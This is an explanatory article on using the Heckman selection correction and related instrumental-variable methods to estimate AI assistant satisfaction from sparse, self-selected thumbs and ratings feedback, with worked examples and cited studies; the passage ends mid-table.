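# Heckman selection correction for selectively recorded AI feedback and logs: which of its assumptions can be checked

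## Why the interactions that get recorded differ from the rest

The Heckman correction is a statistical method for data in which some outcomes are missing, possibly for reasons related to the outcomes themselves. The economist James Heckman developed it in the 1970s while working on a problem about wages. Surveys record wages only for women who have jobs. Women decide whether to take a job partly based on what it would pay, so the average wage of working women is a poor guide to what all women could earn. *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1977) adds that working women don't necessarily have higher earning power than other women, so the average can be too high or too low.

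Companies that run AI assistants have a gap of the same kind. Suppose an operator wants to know the average quality of its assistant, measured as the share of conversations that leave the user satisfied. Users can click a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down button, and about one in a hundred does. An interaction whose outcome (here, the click) reaches the data is a recorded interaction. The others are unrecorded, and the recorded share is the response rate. The operator can average the recorded outcomes, but that figure misses its target by a definite amount:

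average over recorded − average over all = Cov(Y, R) / P(R = 1)

Here Y is the outcome, R is 1 for a recorded interaction and 0 for an unrecorded one, and the covariance Cov(Y, R) measures how much recording and good outcomes go together. The equation is an identity, so it holds without any assumptions. The covariance is divided by the response rate P(R = 1), so a weak link between satisfaction and clicking can produce a large error when few people click. More traffic does not shrink the error, because the number of interactions does not appear in the equation.

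*Mitigating the Participation Bias by Balancing Extreme Ratings* (Guo, Kong and Liu, 2025) gives an example with two possible ratings. Half of all raters would rate a service 1 and half would rate it 2, so the true average is 1.5. Everyone with a 1 reports it, but people with a 2 report it with probability q. As the number of raters grows, the recorded average approaches (1 + 2q)/(1 + q). If q is 0.1, that is about 1.09, close to the lowest possible score of 1, even though half the users like the service.

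### How few interactions carry a rating

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant inside the company's programming environment. Over nine weeks, they held about 6,300 conversations containing some 36,000 turns. They rated about 200 of those turns, or 0.6%, spread over about 120 conversations. Nam and colleagues attribute this to developers having little reason to interrupt their work to click a rating.

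Newer figures from other products are about as low. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) found that users left thumbs feedback on fewer than 2% of the reports written by the Allen Institute's research assistant. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that users of a public tool that comments on research papers voted on about 2.5% of the comments, 407 up and 283 down. At Tencent, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant (0.16%) in *UXBench*. Using filters, they also found 10,337 cases in the same sessions of a user repeating a question and 4,773 of a user rephrasing one. Users may repeat a question for reasons other than displeasure, but if even a small share of those who did were unhappy, very few of the unhappy users pressed the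 dislike button.

Users give more feedback when they are asked for it. Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, studied a cooking and do-it-yourself helper on Amazon's Alexa that asked for a score from 1 to 5 at the end of each conversation. Users gave one in 16.7% of some 30,000 conversations. The scores averaged 3.44 and clustered at 1 and 5, which Ferreira and colleagues take as a sign that people mostly answer after a very good or very bad experience. They may be right, but scores would also cluster at both ends if everybody answered and the helper either found the recipe or didn't. The recorded scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

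The difficulty is that the developers chose the turns themselves, not that there are too few turns. If someone had drawn 200 of Google's 36,000 turns at random and learned whether each satisfied its developer, they would know the satisfied share to within about seven percentage points either way. That margin of error applies only to a random draw, so it doesn't measure how far an estimate based on the developers' choices is from the truth.

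In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 563,612 rated interactions with the company's assistant Claude, 79.8% of them with a thumbs-up. They describe the raters as "a self-selected subset", think it likely that very good and very bad interactions are both over-represented, and warn against comparing absolute rates in this data with rates in general traffic. If dissatisfied users are three times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating, a recorded thumbs-up share of 79.8% corresponds to a true satisfied share of 92%. If satisfied users are three times as likely to leave one, the true share is 57%, and the ratings fit both cases equally well.

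An operator also has to decide whether it wants to estimate the average user rating or the average reviewer rating, because a reviewer's rating can't simply replace a missing one from the user. Ferreira and colleagues had three annotators score 100 of the rated conversations from the user's point of view. The annotators agreed fairly well with one another (a kappa of 0.59, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) but poorly with the users (0.22).

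### Missing at random and missing not at random

Whether the recorded interactions can be used to draw conclusions about the others depends on why the others weren't recorded. Statisticians distinguish three cases. The definitions use one more symbol, X, for everything the operator observes about every interaction, such as its topic, its length or the user's device.

Outcomes are *missing completely at random* (MCAR) when every interaction has the same chance of being recorded, regardless of its features X and outcome Y: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1). For example, a logging fault that deletes a random tenth of all ratings reduces the sample size but does not bias the average rating.

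Outcomes are *missing at random* (MAR) when the chance of recording may vary with observed features but does not depend on the outcome once those features are known: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). For example, an assistant might request ratings more often after writing tasks than after coding tasks, while within each kind of task, whether users respond does not depend on how satisfied they are.

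Outcomes are *missing not at random* (MNAR) when the chance of recording them depends on the outcome itself, even after the operator has taken every observed feature into account. For example, two people ask the same coding question on the same day from the same kind of account. One gets a program that crashes and clicks thumbs-down, while the other gets a working program, copies it and closes the window without rating it.

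The usual remedy for an unbalanced sample is reweighting. The operator computes the average outcome within each group of interactions that share the same features, then combines these averages using each group's share of all interactions instead of its share of the ratings. Under MAR this gives the correct overall average, because the recorded interactions in each group are a random sample of that group. The only other requirement is that every group contain some recorded interactions.

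In an invented example, the remedy works in one version and fails in another. An assistant handles 5,000 coding conversations, of which 90% satisfy the user, and 5,000 writing conversations, of which 60% do, so the true overall share is 75%. In the MAR version, 1% of coding users and 4% of writing users leave a rating, whether or not they are satisfied. In the MNAR version, 1% of satisfied users and 4% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, regardless of topic.

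| | True share satisfied | Ratings under MAR (positive) | Ratings under MNAR (positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 90% | 50 (45) | 65 (45) |
| Writing | 60% | 200 (120) | 110 (30) |
| Raw average of ratings | | 66% | 43% |
| Average after reweighting by topic | | 75% | 48% |

Reweighting by topic removes the whole error under MAR, but under MNAR it moves the estimate only from 43% to 48%, which is still 27 points below the true value. It cannot correct the imbalance within each topic. Finer groups help only to the extent that they separate satisfied users from dissatisfied ones. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) treats feedback on language models as MNAR and calls it "a strong assumption" that clicking is unrelated to quality even within a narrow topic.

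MAR and MNAR are thus relative to what the operator logs. If X measured each user's satisfaction perfectly, Y would explain nothing further about which interactions get recorded, and every mechanism would count as MAR. Real transcripts seem to miss a good deal of what users feel, which leaves room for those feelings to affect whether users click in ways that no observed feature captures. Ferreira and colleagues correlated 39 features of a conversation with its rating, and the strongest positive correlation, for progress through the task, was 0.26. Hong and colleagues tested how well 26 language models could tell from a whole dialogue whether the user's feedback was good or bad. On a test set split evenly between the two, where chance is 50%, the best of these models, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 75.3% of the time, and a model trained for the purpose reached 77.2%. Both results come from interactions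 with some feedback signal and may not carry over to silent users.

### Other ways for an outcome to go unrecorded

Users who do not rate are the most familiar source of missing outcomes. Outcomes are also missing when human reviewers read only the transcripts that a filter flags. Requiring consent excludes other interactions. The logs that Hong and colleagues used came from users who had joined an opt-in programme, and the dataset that Haddad and colleagues released is also opt-in. Some data are missing because they expire. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited period and rated ones for longer, so Sharma and colleagues had to use ratings to look back over the previous year. A developer may also test a model on twenty tasks and publish only twelve of the results.

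Analysts also filter the data. Nam and colleagues kept only developers who had made more than ten requests, to exclude people trying the tool out. Ferreira and colleagues dropped conversations with fewer than three turns, and those in which more than a tenth of the turns were unrelated to the helper's purpose. Both choices are sensible, but both may discard people who gave up early. Heckman distinguished self-selection by the people under study from selection by the analyst, and held that the two distort a regression in the same way. A rating in a research dataset may have passed through several filters, because the user consented, the conversation was kept past the deletion date, and it met the analyst's criteria. Each of these conditions can be separately related to quality.

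### Whether the unrecorded cases leave a trace

Some of these routes produce what Heckman called a *censored* sample, which the analyst can use to estimate the probability that any given case would be recorded. Others produce a *truncated* sample, which does not allow that estimate.

An operator's full server log is a censored sample because it includes the topic, length, device and time of day of unrated conversations, and lacks only their ratings. The operator can therefore work out, for example, that phone users rate twice as often as desktop users. A file that holds only the rated conversations is a truncated sample. If it contains more phone users than desktop users, nobody can tell from the file whether phone users rate more readily or are more numerous. Published test results are usually a truncated sample too, since outsiders seldom learn how many results went unpublished.

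In the case between these two, only the total number of interactions is known. Guo and colleagues treat this case separately. Their example is a teacher who knows how many students took the course but not what those who didn't respond thought, in contrast to a film site that cannot know how many people saw the film. The total gives the overall response rate, but not how that rate varies across kinds of interaction. The standard Heckman correction needs that variation because its first step is a model of which interactions get recorded.

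A month's ratings belong to a censored sample while that month's unrated conversations are still on the server, and to a truncated sample once the operator deletes those conversations. Heckman observed that this distinction disappears when the analyst has prior information on the probability of recording. An operator that saved a table of response rates by topic, device and user type before each deletion would have this information for those features, without keeping any conversations.

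### The level of quality and the effect of a feature

So far the target has been the average outcome over all interactions. Operators often want to know how a feature affects quality instead, such as whether a new model version satisfies more users than the old one or whether longer answers do worse. Selective recording can bias either estimate without biasing the other.

Write the outcome as Y = a + bX + U, where b is the effect of the feature X and U collects every other influence on quality, averaging zero over all interactions. Among recorded interactions the expected outcome is

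E(Y | X, R = 1) = a + bX + E(U | X, R = 1)

The last term comes from selection. If it has the same value at every X, a regression on the recorded interactions still gives the right slope b, and only the intercept a is wrong. Suppose the recorded users of both the old and the new model give ratings half a star lower than users at large would. Both models' average ratings are then half a star too low, but the difference between them is correct. Heckman showed that this happens when the influences on recording are unrelated to the features in the outcome regression.

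That condition is hard to meet when satisfaction itself affects who clicks, since a feature that changes satisfaction then also changes who clicks. In the MNAR version of the invented example, the true satisfaction rate is 30 points higher for coding than for writing, but the gap in the ratings is 42 points. The odds ratio is still correct. Among all users, the odds of satisfaction (satisfied users per dissatisfied user) are 9 for coding and 1.5 for writing, a ratio of 6. Among the ratings they are 2.25 and 0.375, also a ratio of 6, because selective clicking divided both odds by four. The ratio would be wrong if dissatisfaction increased clicking by a larger factor among coders than among writers.

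Selection can also make a feature appear to affect quality when it doesn't. In Heckman's example, having children makes a mother less likely to take a job, so in a regression on working women only, children can appear to lower wages even where they have no causal effect. Similarly, if an assistant's rating buttons are in plain view on phones but behind a menu on desktops, mostly annoyed users will look for them on desktops, and the assistant can appear to do worse there even though its answers are identical. Heckman accepted such a spurious predictor as evidence of selection. But the intercept, and with it the estimated average quality, may be biased even when no such predictor appears.

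Sharma and colleagues' findings are of this second kind. The monthly share of thumbs-up rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and they regard trends within the ratings as informative even though the absolute rates are not comparable with general traffic. The trends are informative as long as rating habits stay stable, but they list a change in who gives feedback among the possible reasons for other trends in the same data. They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline to conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For that gap to hold among all users, satisfaction must affect how likely users are to click thumbs-up about equally in both kinds of conversation. Someone who has come to lean on the assistant may be quicker to click thumbs-up when pleased, which would look the same in the ratings as being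 pleased more often.

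## How the two-step correction works

The term E(U | X, R = 1) biases a regression on recorded interactions. The Heckman correction uses the pattern of recorded and unrecorded interactions to estimate this term, then adds the estimate to the regression as an extra variable.

The idea came out of research on women's wages. Gronau (1973), in *Wage Comparisons*, treated working women's wages as the accepted part of a wider range of offers. He sorted 26,530 married women from the 1960 US census into 1,152 cells by race, age, education, number of young children and family income apart from the wife's earnings. He used the share of each cell in the labour force and tables of the normal distribution to calculate a correction term, then regressed average log wages on it. Before the correction, with wages standardised for age and education, white women with two or more children under six appeared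 to earn 7% more than those with none. After the correction, their typical wage offer was 34% lower.

Gronau's derivation of the correction term drew on comments by the economist H. Gregg Lewis, who published remarks alongside the journal version of the paper in 1974. That year Heckman published a model for estimating married women's wages, their hours and their decision to work. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2000), in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden*, Heckman's papers of 1976 and 1979 offered simpler ways to compute a correction, and the method became standard in applied economics. The 1979 paper is the published version of *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error*.

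### The two equations and the lambda term

The outcome equation, which covers every interaction, is the earlier Y = a + bX + U extended to any number of features:

y = x′β + u

Here x is a list of observed features, including a constant, β lists their effects, and x′β is the sum of each feature times its effect. The error u stands for the same unobserved influences as U and has standard deviation σ.

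The selection equation determines which outcomes enter the data:

y is recorded if w′γ + v > 0

The list w holds the observed features that affect recording, and γ holds their effects. The selection index w′γ is the sum of the features weighted by those effects. The error v stands for unobserved influences on recording, such as a user's mood or habit of giving feedback. The data show only whether w′γ + v is above zero, not its size, so its scale is arbitrary, and by convention v has a standard deviation of 1. The error correlation ρ is the correlation between u and v. If ρ is negative, interactions that turned out worse than their features predict are also more likely to be rated than their features predict.

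Suppose that u and v are jointly normal and unrelated to x and w. Among recorded interactions, the average outcome is then

E(y | x, w, recorded) = x′β + E(u | v > −w′γ)

Joint normality makes it possible to split u into a multiple of v and a remainder that is independent of v, so that u = ρσv + e. The remainder e averages zero whatever the value of v, which leaves

E(u | v > −w′γ) = ρσ E(v | v > −w′γ)

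The last factor is the average of a standard normal variable above a cutoff. Write φ for the normal density and Φ for the normal cumulative probability. The slope of φ(v) is −vφ(v), so the integral of vφ(v) above the cutoff is simply the density at the cutoff, φ(w′γ). Dividing by the probability of being above the cutoff, Φ(w′γ), gives the inverse Mills ratio:

λ(w′γ) = φ(w′γ) / Φ(w′γ)

Together these steps produce the equation on which the correction rests:

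E(y | x, w, recorded) = x′β + ρσλ(w′γ)

λ is the average, among recorded interactions, of the unobserved factors that make recording more likely, measured in standard deviations. It depends only on the response rate Φ(w′γ). It is 0.03 at a response rate of 99%, 0.80 at 50%, 2.06 at 5% and 2.67 at 1%. Even a weak error correlation therefore matters when few people respond. If ρ is 0.1 and the response rate is 1%, the recorded average is too high by 0.27 standard deviations of u.

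Heckman treated selection as an omitted variable because a regression of y on x among recorded interactions leaves out the λ term in this equation. If a feature affects both the outcome and whether an interaction is recorded, λ varies with that feature, and the feature's coefficient absorbs part of the effect of λ. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of education, which raises both wages and the chance of working. Women who work despite having little education tend to have unobserved characteristics that make them much more likely to work. If ρ is positive, they also tend to earn more than their education predicts, so the regression understates how much education raises wages.

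### The two steps

An operator can't observe λ but can estimate it from a log that includes the unrecorded interactions. The first step is to fit a probit regression, a model in which the chance of recording is Φ(w′γ), to all interactions. The operator chooses the γ that makes the observed pattern of recorded and unrecorded interactions most probable, then puts this estimate into the formula for λ to get a value of λ for each recorded interaction.

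Step two is an ordinary least-squares regression of y on x and the estimated λ, using only the recorded interactions. The coefficient on λ estimates the product ρσ, and the other coefficients estimate β, the effects of the features among all interactions. To estimate the average outcome, the operator computes x′β for every interaction, including the unrecorded ones, and averages the results. The operator leaves out the λ term because it applies only to the recorded group.

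The response rate has to vary across interactions. If it were constant, λ would also be constant, and the regression could not separate its effect from the intercept, as Heckman showed in an appendix.

The manual entry for *heckman*, a command in the statistics program Stata, applies the method to a fictional dataset of 2,000 women, of whom 1,343 work. The wage depends on education and age, and the probit uses both of these plus marital status and number of children. In step two, the coefficient on λ is 4.00. Dividing it by the estimated σ of 5.95 gives an error correlation of 0.67, meaning that women who could earn more than their age and education predict are also more likely to work.

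### A randomised request to rate

The whole calculation can be done by hand in a small invented example. An operator wants to know the average rating, from 1 to 10, that its assistant would get if every user answered. It randomly assigns conversations to two arms. In one arm, users can leave a rating if they look for the button. In the other, the assistant also asks them for one.

| | No request | Request |
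|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 5% | 15% |
| Selection index w′γ | −1.645 | −1.036 |
| λ | 2.063 | 1.554 |
| Average recorded rating | 5.0 | 5.2 |

Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike, so the average over all interactions, μ, is the same in both arms, provided that the request changes who answers and not what they think of the assistant. With no other features in the model, x′β is just μ, and the probit reproduces the two response rates exactly. Step two then reduces to two equations with two unknowns:

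5.0 = μ + 2.063ρσ

5.2 = μ + 1.554ρσ

Subtracting one equation from the other gives ρσ = −0.2/0.508, or about −0.39. The estimated average over all interactions is then 5.0 + 0.39 × 2.063, or about 5.81, which is higher than the average in either arm. ρσ is negative because the arm with more reluctant raters has the higher average, which suggests that users who rate without being asked are unusually dissatisfied. The model extrapolates that trend to users who did not answer even when asked.

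The calculation draws a straight line through two points, at λ = 2.063 and λ = 1.554, and takes its height at λ = 0, where everyone responds, as the estimated average. The operator is therefore extrapolating to a 100% response rate from data on rates of up to 15%. The line is straight in λ because the errors are assumed to be jointly normal, and another error distribution would generally produce a different average from the same four numbers.

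A small correlation between the errors can produce this correction. If the recorded ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, σ is about 2.53 and ρ is about −0.16. At a response rate of 5%, this correlation lowers the average recorded rating by 0.8 points.

### How the correction amplifies error

Substituting the solution for ρσ into the equation for the arm without a request gives

μ = 5.0 + [2.063 / (2.063 − 1.554)] × (5.2 − 5.0) = 5.0 + 4.06 × 0.2

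The correction therefore multiplies the gap between the arms, and any error in that gap, by about four. If the average in the request arm had been 5.1 instead of 5.2, the estimate would have been 5.41, and with an average of 5.3 it would have been 6.22.

Collecting terms shows what happens to the standard error. The estimate is 4.06 times the average in the request arm minus 3.06 times the average in the other. If each average has a standard error of 0.05 and the arms are independent, the standard error of the estimate is

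0.05 × √(4.06² + 3.06²) ≈ 0.25

The corrected average has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 6.3, whereas each arm's own average is accurate to within about 0.1 as a description of the people who rated. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a standard error of 0.05 requires 2,500 ratings per arm. At a 5% response rate, that means 50,000 conversations in the arm without a request. Reducing the corrected average's standard error to 0.05 would require about 26 times as many ratings in each arm, and so about 1.3 million conversations in the arm without a request.

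The multiplier depends on how far apart the two values of λ are. If the request raised the response rate only from 5% to 6%, the multiplier would be about 27, and the same standard errors of 0.05 would produce a standard error of about 1.85, too large to be useful on a ten-point scale. If the request raised the response rate to 50%, the multiplier would be 1.6 and the standard error 0.09. An operator planning such an experiment therefore gains more from a request that many people answer than from a longer run with a request that few people answer.

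Heckman lost precision in the same way in his own application. He used data on 1,735 married women, 812 of whom worked, to estimate working women's annual hours. Without λ in the regression, he estimated that each child under six reduced a working mother's hours by 141. With λ, the estimated reduction was 925 hours. He explained that only the women most inclined to work keep their jobs after having a child, so the regression without λ understates much of the child's effect on any one woman. But the standard error implied by his test statistics also rose, from about 54 hours to about 336. His hours equation had no instrument, so λ was a function of the same variables already in the regression.

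### Why ordinary standard errors are wrong

The standard errors that regression software prints for step two are not valid in general, even when every assumption of the model holds. The software treats the estimated λ as data, although it carries sampling error from step one. Because all the values of λ come from the same estimate of γ, their errors are correlated across interactions, and a formula that assumes independent errors does not account for that correlation.

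The recorded outcomes also have unequal variances. Selection removes part of the distribution of v, which also reduces the variance of u. The remaining variance is σ²(1 − ρ²δ), where δ = λ(λ + w′γ) lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when recording is rarer. The average squared residual from step two therefore understates σ², and the program has to add back the missing part before computing ρ.

Toomet and Henningsen (2008), in *Sample Selection Models in R*, give the covariance matrix that accounts for both problems. Let M be the table of features and estimated λ for the recorded interactions, and let W be the table of their selection features. Let Δ be a diagonal matrix of the values of δ, I the identity matrix, and V the covariance matrix of the probit coefficients. The covariance matrix of the step-two coefficients is

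σ²(M′M)⁻¹ [M′(I − ρ²Δ)M + Q] (M′M)⁻¹, with Q = ρ²(M′ΔW)V(W′ΔM)

The I − ρ²Δ term adjusts for the unequal variances, and Q accounts for the uncertainty in the probit estimates. Both adjustments vanish when ρ is zero. Heckman concluded that the ordinary standard errors are therefore correct for testing the hypothesis of no selection bias, but not for building confidence intervals when there is bias. Analysts can also use the bootstrap, which repeats both steps on many resampled copies of the data and measures how much the estimates vary.

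In the running example, allowing for the uncertainty from step one raises the standard error only from 0.254 to 0.255, because 50,000 conversations in one arm and about 16,700 in the other give the operator precise estimates of the response rates. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from multiplying the gap between two noisy averages.

### Estimating both equations at once

Maximum likelihood estimates β, γ, σ and ρ together, by finding the values that make the whole dataset most probable. An unrecorded interaction contributes the probability of not being recorded, Φ(−w′γ). A recorded one contributes the density of its outcome times the probability of recording given that outcome. Under joint normality, someone who knows u expects v to be ρu/σ, with a remaining variance of 1 − ρ², so this probability is

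P(recorded | x, w, y) = Φ( [w′γ + ρ(y − x′β)/σ] / √(1 − ρ²) )

This formula shows what kind of MNAR recording the Heckman model allows. The outcome y affects the chance of recording unless ρ is zero, in which case y drops out and the outcomes are missing at random given x and w. The model assumes that the probit index for recording is linear in the outcome, so it cannot represent users who rate when they are either delighted or furious.

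The log-likelihood adds up ln Φ(−w′γ) over the unrecorded interactions and, over the recorded ones,

ln Φ( [w′γ + ρ(y − x′β)/σ] / √(1 − ρ²) ) − ½[(y − x′β)/σ]² − ln(σ√(2π))

People once chose between the two versions by cost. Toomet and Henningsen report that in 1976 the computing for Heckman's two-step estimates cost $15, and for the maximum-likelihood estimates $700. Both are now cheap, and maximum likelihood is the default in Stata. When the model is right, maximum likelihood makes fuller use of the data. In Stata's fictional wage data, its estimate of ρσ is 4.22 with a standard error of 0.40, while the two-step estimate is 4.00 with a standard error of 0.61. Part of the gain in precision comes from using the shape of the distribution of recorded outcomes, which the two-step regression ignores, so maximum likelihood depends more on joint normality.

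The likelihood can have several local peaks, so programs usually start the search from the two-step estimates. Even then, the search can fail on small samples. Stata reports a simulated dataset of 150 cases, 63 of them recorded, in which the search settled on an error correlation (ρ) of exactly 1. The data were simulated from the Heckman model, and other random draws from it caused no trouble. The two-step method avoids this failure, but it computes ρ by dividing one estimate by another, so the result can fall outside the range from −1 to 1. *Selection Models*, part of the documentation for the statistics program SAS, warns that this happens often. An estimate outside the range, or stuck at −1 or 1, is a reason to distrust the fitted model.

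Estimates can still be imprecise in less extreme samples. Toomet and Henningsen simulated 500 cases that met every assumption, with a true error correlation of −0.7 and a true slope of 1. Using the 328 recorded cases and the selection data, they estimated the correlation at −0.54 and the slope at 0.73 by maximum likelihood, with standard errors of about 0.15 and 0.16. Their intercept estimate was almost exactly the true value of zero, whereas a regression on the recorded cases had put it well below zero.

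### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes only two values, so its error cannot be normal. The bivariate probit with selection, which Wynand van de Ven and Bernard van Praag introduced in 1981, instead assumes that the error u is normal in an unobserved degree of satisfaction, y* = x′β + u. A user who leaves a rating gives a thumbs-up if y* is above zero and a thumbs-down otherwise. The model sets σ to 1 because the scale of y* is arbitrary, and it keeps the same selection equation.

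Stata's *heckprobit* fits this model by maximum likelihood. Each interaction has one of three results, with these probabilities:

| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| Recorded thumbs-up | Φ₂(x′β, w′γ, ρ) |
| Recorded thumbs-down | Φ₂(−x′β, w′γ, −ρ) |
| Unrecorded | Φ(−w′γ) |

Φ₂(a, b, ρ) is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ fall below a and b respectively. The log-likelihood is the sum of the log probabilities of the results that occurred. Adding λ to an ordinary probit on the recorded thumbs is only an approximation, because u is no longer normal once selection cuts off part of the distribution of v.

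The estimated share of satisfied users among all interactions is the average of Φ(x′β). Suppose this share is 80% and ρ is −0.3. The model then predicts a thumbs-up share of 59% in an arm with a 5% response rate and 65% in an arm with a 15% response rate. An operator who sees these shares and response rates can solve for the 80%. The six-point difference between the arms would then imply that the 59% in the arm without a request is 21 points too low.

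For ratings with a few ordered levels, such as one to five stars, Stata's *heckoprobit* fits an ordered probit with selection. This model replaces the single threshold at zero with a threshold between each pair of neighbouring levels. The running example treats its ten-point ratings as continuous instead.

Yes/no outcomes carry less information than ratings on a scale, and a small sample of them may provide almost no information about the error correlation. Stata's example for its command uses 95 households and treats private school attendance as if it were observed only for the 59 that voted for a tax increase. The estimated correlation is −0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.999 to 0.96.

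## The exclusion restriction and what happens without it

The randomised request to rate is an example of an *instrument*, a variable that changes the chance of being recorded and is meant to have no other link to the outcome. The *exclusion restriction* is the assumption that the instrument belongs in the selection equation but not in the outcome equation. In practice, people use that name for four conditions at once, and an instrument can meet some but not others.

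### What an instrument has to do

*Relevance* means the instrument changes the response rate by a useful amount. A request that nobody notices fails this condition, and one that raises the response rate only from 5% to 6% barely meets it.

*Independence* means that the instrument is unrelated to the unobserved influences on recording and on the outcome. Random assignment ensures this. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Multiplicative Instrumental Variable Model for Data Missing Not-at-Random*, give an example from a household survey in Mochudi, Botswana, where many people did not take the survey's HIV test. The instrument is the interviewer's experience, which helps to predict whether people agree to the test. The survey assigned interviewers at random, so their experience is unrelated to the health of the people they interviewed. Independence would have failed if the survey had sent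 its most experienced staff to the districts with the most infections. Similarly, if the instrument were whether an AI assistant asked for a rating, independence would fail if the assistant asked mainly after conversations that had gone badly.

*Exclusion* in the narrow sense means that the instrument does not itself change the outcome, which random assignment does not ensure. An interviewer's experience cannot change whether someone has HIV, but a request to rate can change the rating, for instance by annoying the user. If the request in the running example lowered every rating by 0.1 points, the correct estimate of the average without that effect would be 6.22 instead of 5.81, because the correction multiplies the gap between the arms by four.

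*A common direction of effect* means that the instrument doesn't make some users more likely to respond and others less likely. The selection equation assumes this because the instrument adds the same amount to every user's selection index, so anyone who would rate unasked would also rate when asked. The condition fails if some users who would have clicked the button unprompted close a pop-up request in irritation. Kim and Lee (2026) explain in *Point-identifying semiparametric sample selection models with no excluded variable* that two groups with the same response rate can then have different selection bias. One group's raters might be mostly angry users and the other's a mixture, but λ would be the same for both because it depends only on the response rate.

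### Why a valid instrument does not settle the average

An instrument that affects recording but not the outcome is not enough to determine the average outcome. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Luo (2019), in *Distribution Regression with Sample Selection*, show why by counting unknowns. A two-arm experiment with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives four numbers, the response rate in each arm and the share of thumbs-up among each arm's ratings. There are five unknowns: a selection index for each arm, an error correlation for each arm, and the share of satisfied users, which is the same in both arms. Chernozhukov and colleagues remove one unknown by assuming that the instrument does not change the error correlation.

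The Heckman correction makes the same assumption, and the running example is sensitive to it. If the request brings in users who answer out of politeness, so that ρσ is half as large in the request arm as in the other arm, the same ratings and response rates imply an average of 5.32 instead of 5.81.

Zhang and colleagues assume instead that the instrument multiplies every user's chance of *not* responding by the same factor, whatever that user's hidden inclination to respond. The unrecorded users then have the same average outcome in both arms, and it equals

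[E(RY | request) − E(RY | no request)] / [P(R = 1 | request) − P(R = 1 | no request)]

In the running example this is (0.15 × 5.2 − 0.05 × 5.0) / (0.15 − 0.05) = 5.3. This is the average rating among the extra 10% of users who answer because of the request, and the method uses it as the average for everyone who still doesn't answer. The average over all users is then 5.29, half a point below the Heckman estimate from the same four numbers.

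The assumption has an odd consequence at low response rates. Under it, the request cuts every user's chance of not responding by about a tenth, which raises the chance of rating from 1% to 11% for some users but only from 50% to 55% for others. An operator would have to believe that the request adds the most responses among the users least inclined to respond.

### When both equations contain the same variables

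Many analysts have no instrument. Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007), in *Is the Magic Still There?*, reviewed 25 articles in the journal *Criminology* that used some form of the Heckman correction and found potentially valid instruments in only four. They warn against creating an instrument by omitting from the outcome equation a variable that clearly affects the outcome, or by adding to the selection equation a variable that hardly predicts selection.

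Without an instrument, the same features x appear in both equations, so the equation behind the correction becomes

E(y | x, recorded) = x′β + ρσλ(x′γ)

The two-step correction can separate the effects β from the selection term only because λ is curved. If λ were a straight line, λ(t) = a − bt, the right-hand side would be ρσa + x′(β − bρσγ), and a regression could estimate only the combination β − bρσγ, however much data it used.

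With a single yes/no feature, λ takes just two values, so it is an exact linear function of that feature. *Selection Without Exclusion* (Honoré and Hu, 2020) points out that step two then cannot run. The running example avoids this problem because the request is not in the outcome equation.

Features that take more values help only if λ is curved over their range. λ is most curved at response rates of 80 to 90% and nearly straight at low ones. Between response rates of 0.6% and 16%, it falls from 2.82 to 1.53 and stays within about 0.02 of a straight line. Google's coding assistant and the Alexa helper had response rates near the ends of that range.

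An invented example shows how far apart two population averages can be when only such a small bend distinguishes them in the recorded data. An assistant's response rate rises from 0.6% for its shortest conversations to 16% for its longest, with the selection index t spread evenly in between. In one version, users would rate it 5.8 on average at every conversation length, and ρσ is −0.5. In the other, ρ is zero and the average rating rises with t as 5.47 + 0.43t, which gives an average of about 4.7 over all users. Yet the average *recorded* ratings in the two versions differ by no more than about 0.01 at any conversation length. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, reducing the standard error of a single average to 0.01 requires more than 60,000 ratings.

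Bushway and colleagues cite two criminological studies with this problem, in which λ had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the severity of the crime. The researchers could estimate their model only by dropping severity from the equation for sentence length, even though severity obviously influences sentences.

Toomet and Henningsen repeated their simulation of 500 cases with the same variable in both equations. Their estimate of the error correlation, whose true value was −0.7, went from −0.54 to −0.13, and its standard error rose from 0.15 to 0.73, so the data were compatible with almost any correlation. Still without an instrument, they then let the variable range from −5 to 5 instead of from 0 to 1, and the estimate became −0.77 with a standard error of 0.09. With the wider range, some cases were almost certain to be recorded and others almost certain not to be, so the cases covered the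 whole curve of λ. An operator whose most responsive users answer 16% of the time has no cases that were almost certain to be recorded.

### How large the errors get in simulations

Econometricians have studied this mostly with Monte Carlo experiments, which simulate many datasets from a known model and compare the estimates with the truth. Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, surveyed these experiments and recommended checking for collinearity, meaning a near-linear relation between λ and the features, before choosing a method. If there is none, he prefers maximum likelihood, although the two-step method also gives reasonable results. If collinearity is a problem, he found that an ordinary regression on the recorded cases is the most robust of the simple methods. That regression is biased whenever there is selection on unobservables, but its estimates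 can still be closer to the truth than corrected estimates that vary widely from sample to sample.

Honny and Chung (2025), in *Examining the Influence of Regressor Distributions and Exclusion Restrictions*, measured how large these swings get. They simulated samples of 1,000 cases with a true slope of 1 and an error correlation of 0.5, varying the distribution of the feature and the share of unrecorded outcomes. The table gives their results for the two-step correction without an instrument. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error they report.

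| Distribution of the feature | Share unrecorded | Correlation of feature with λ | Typical error in the slope |
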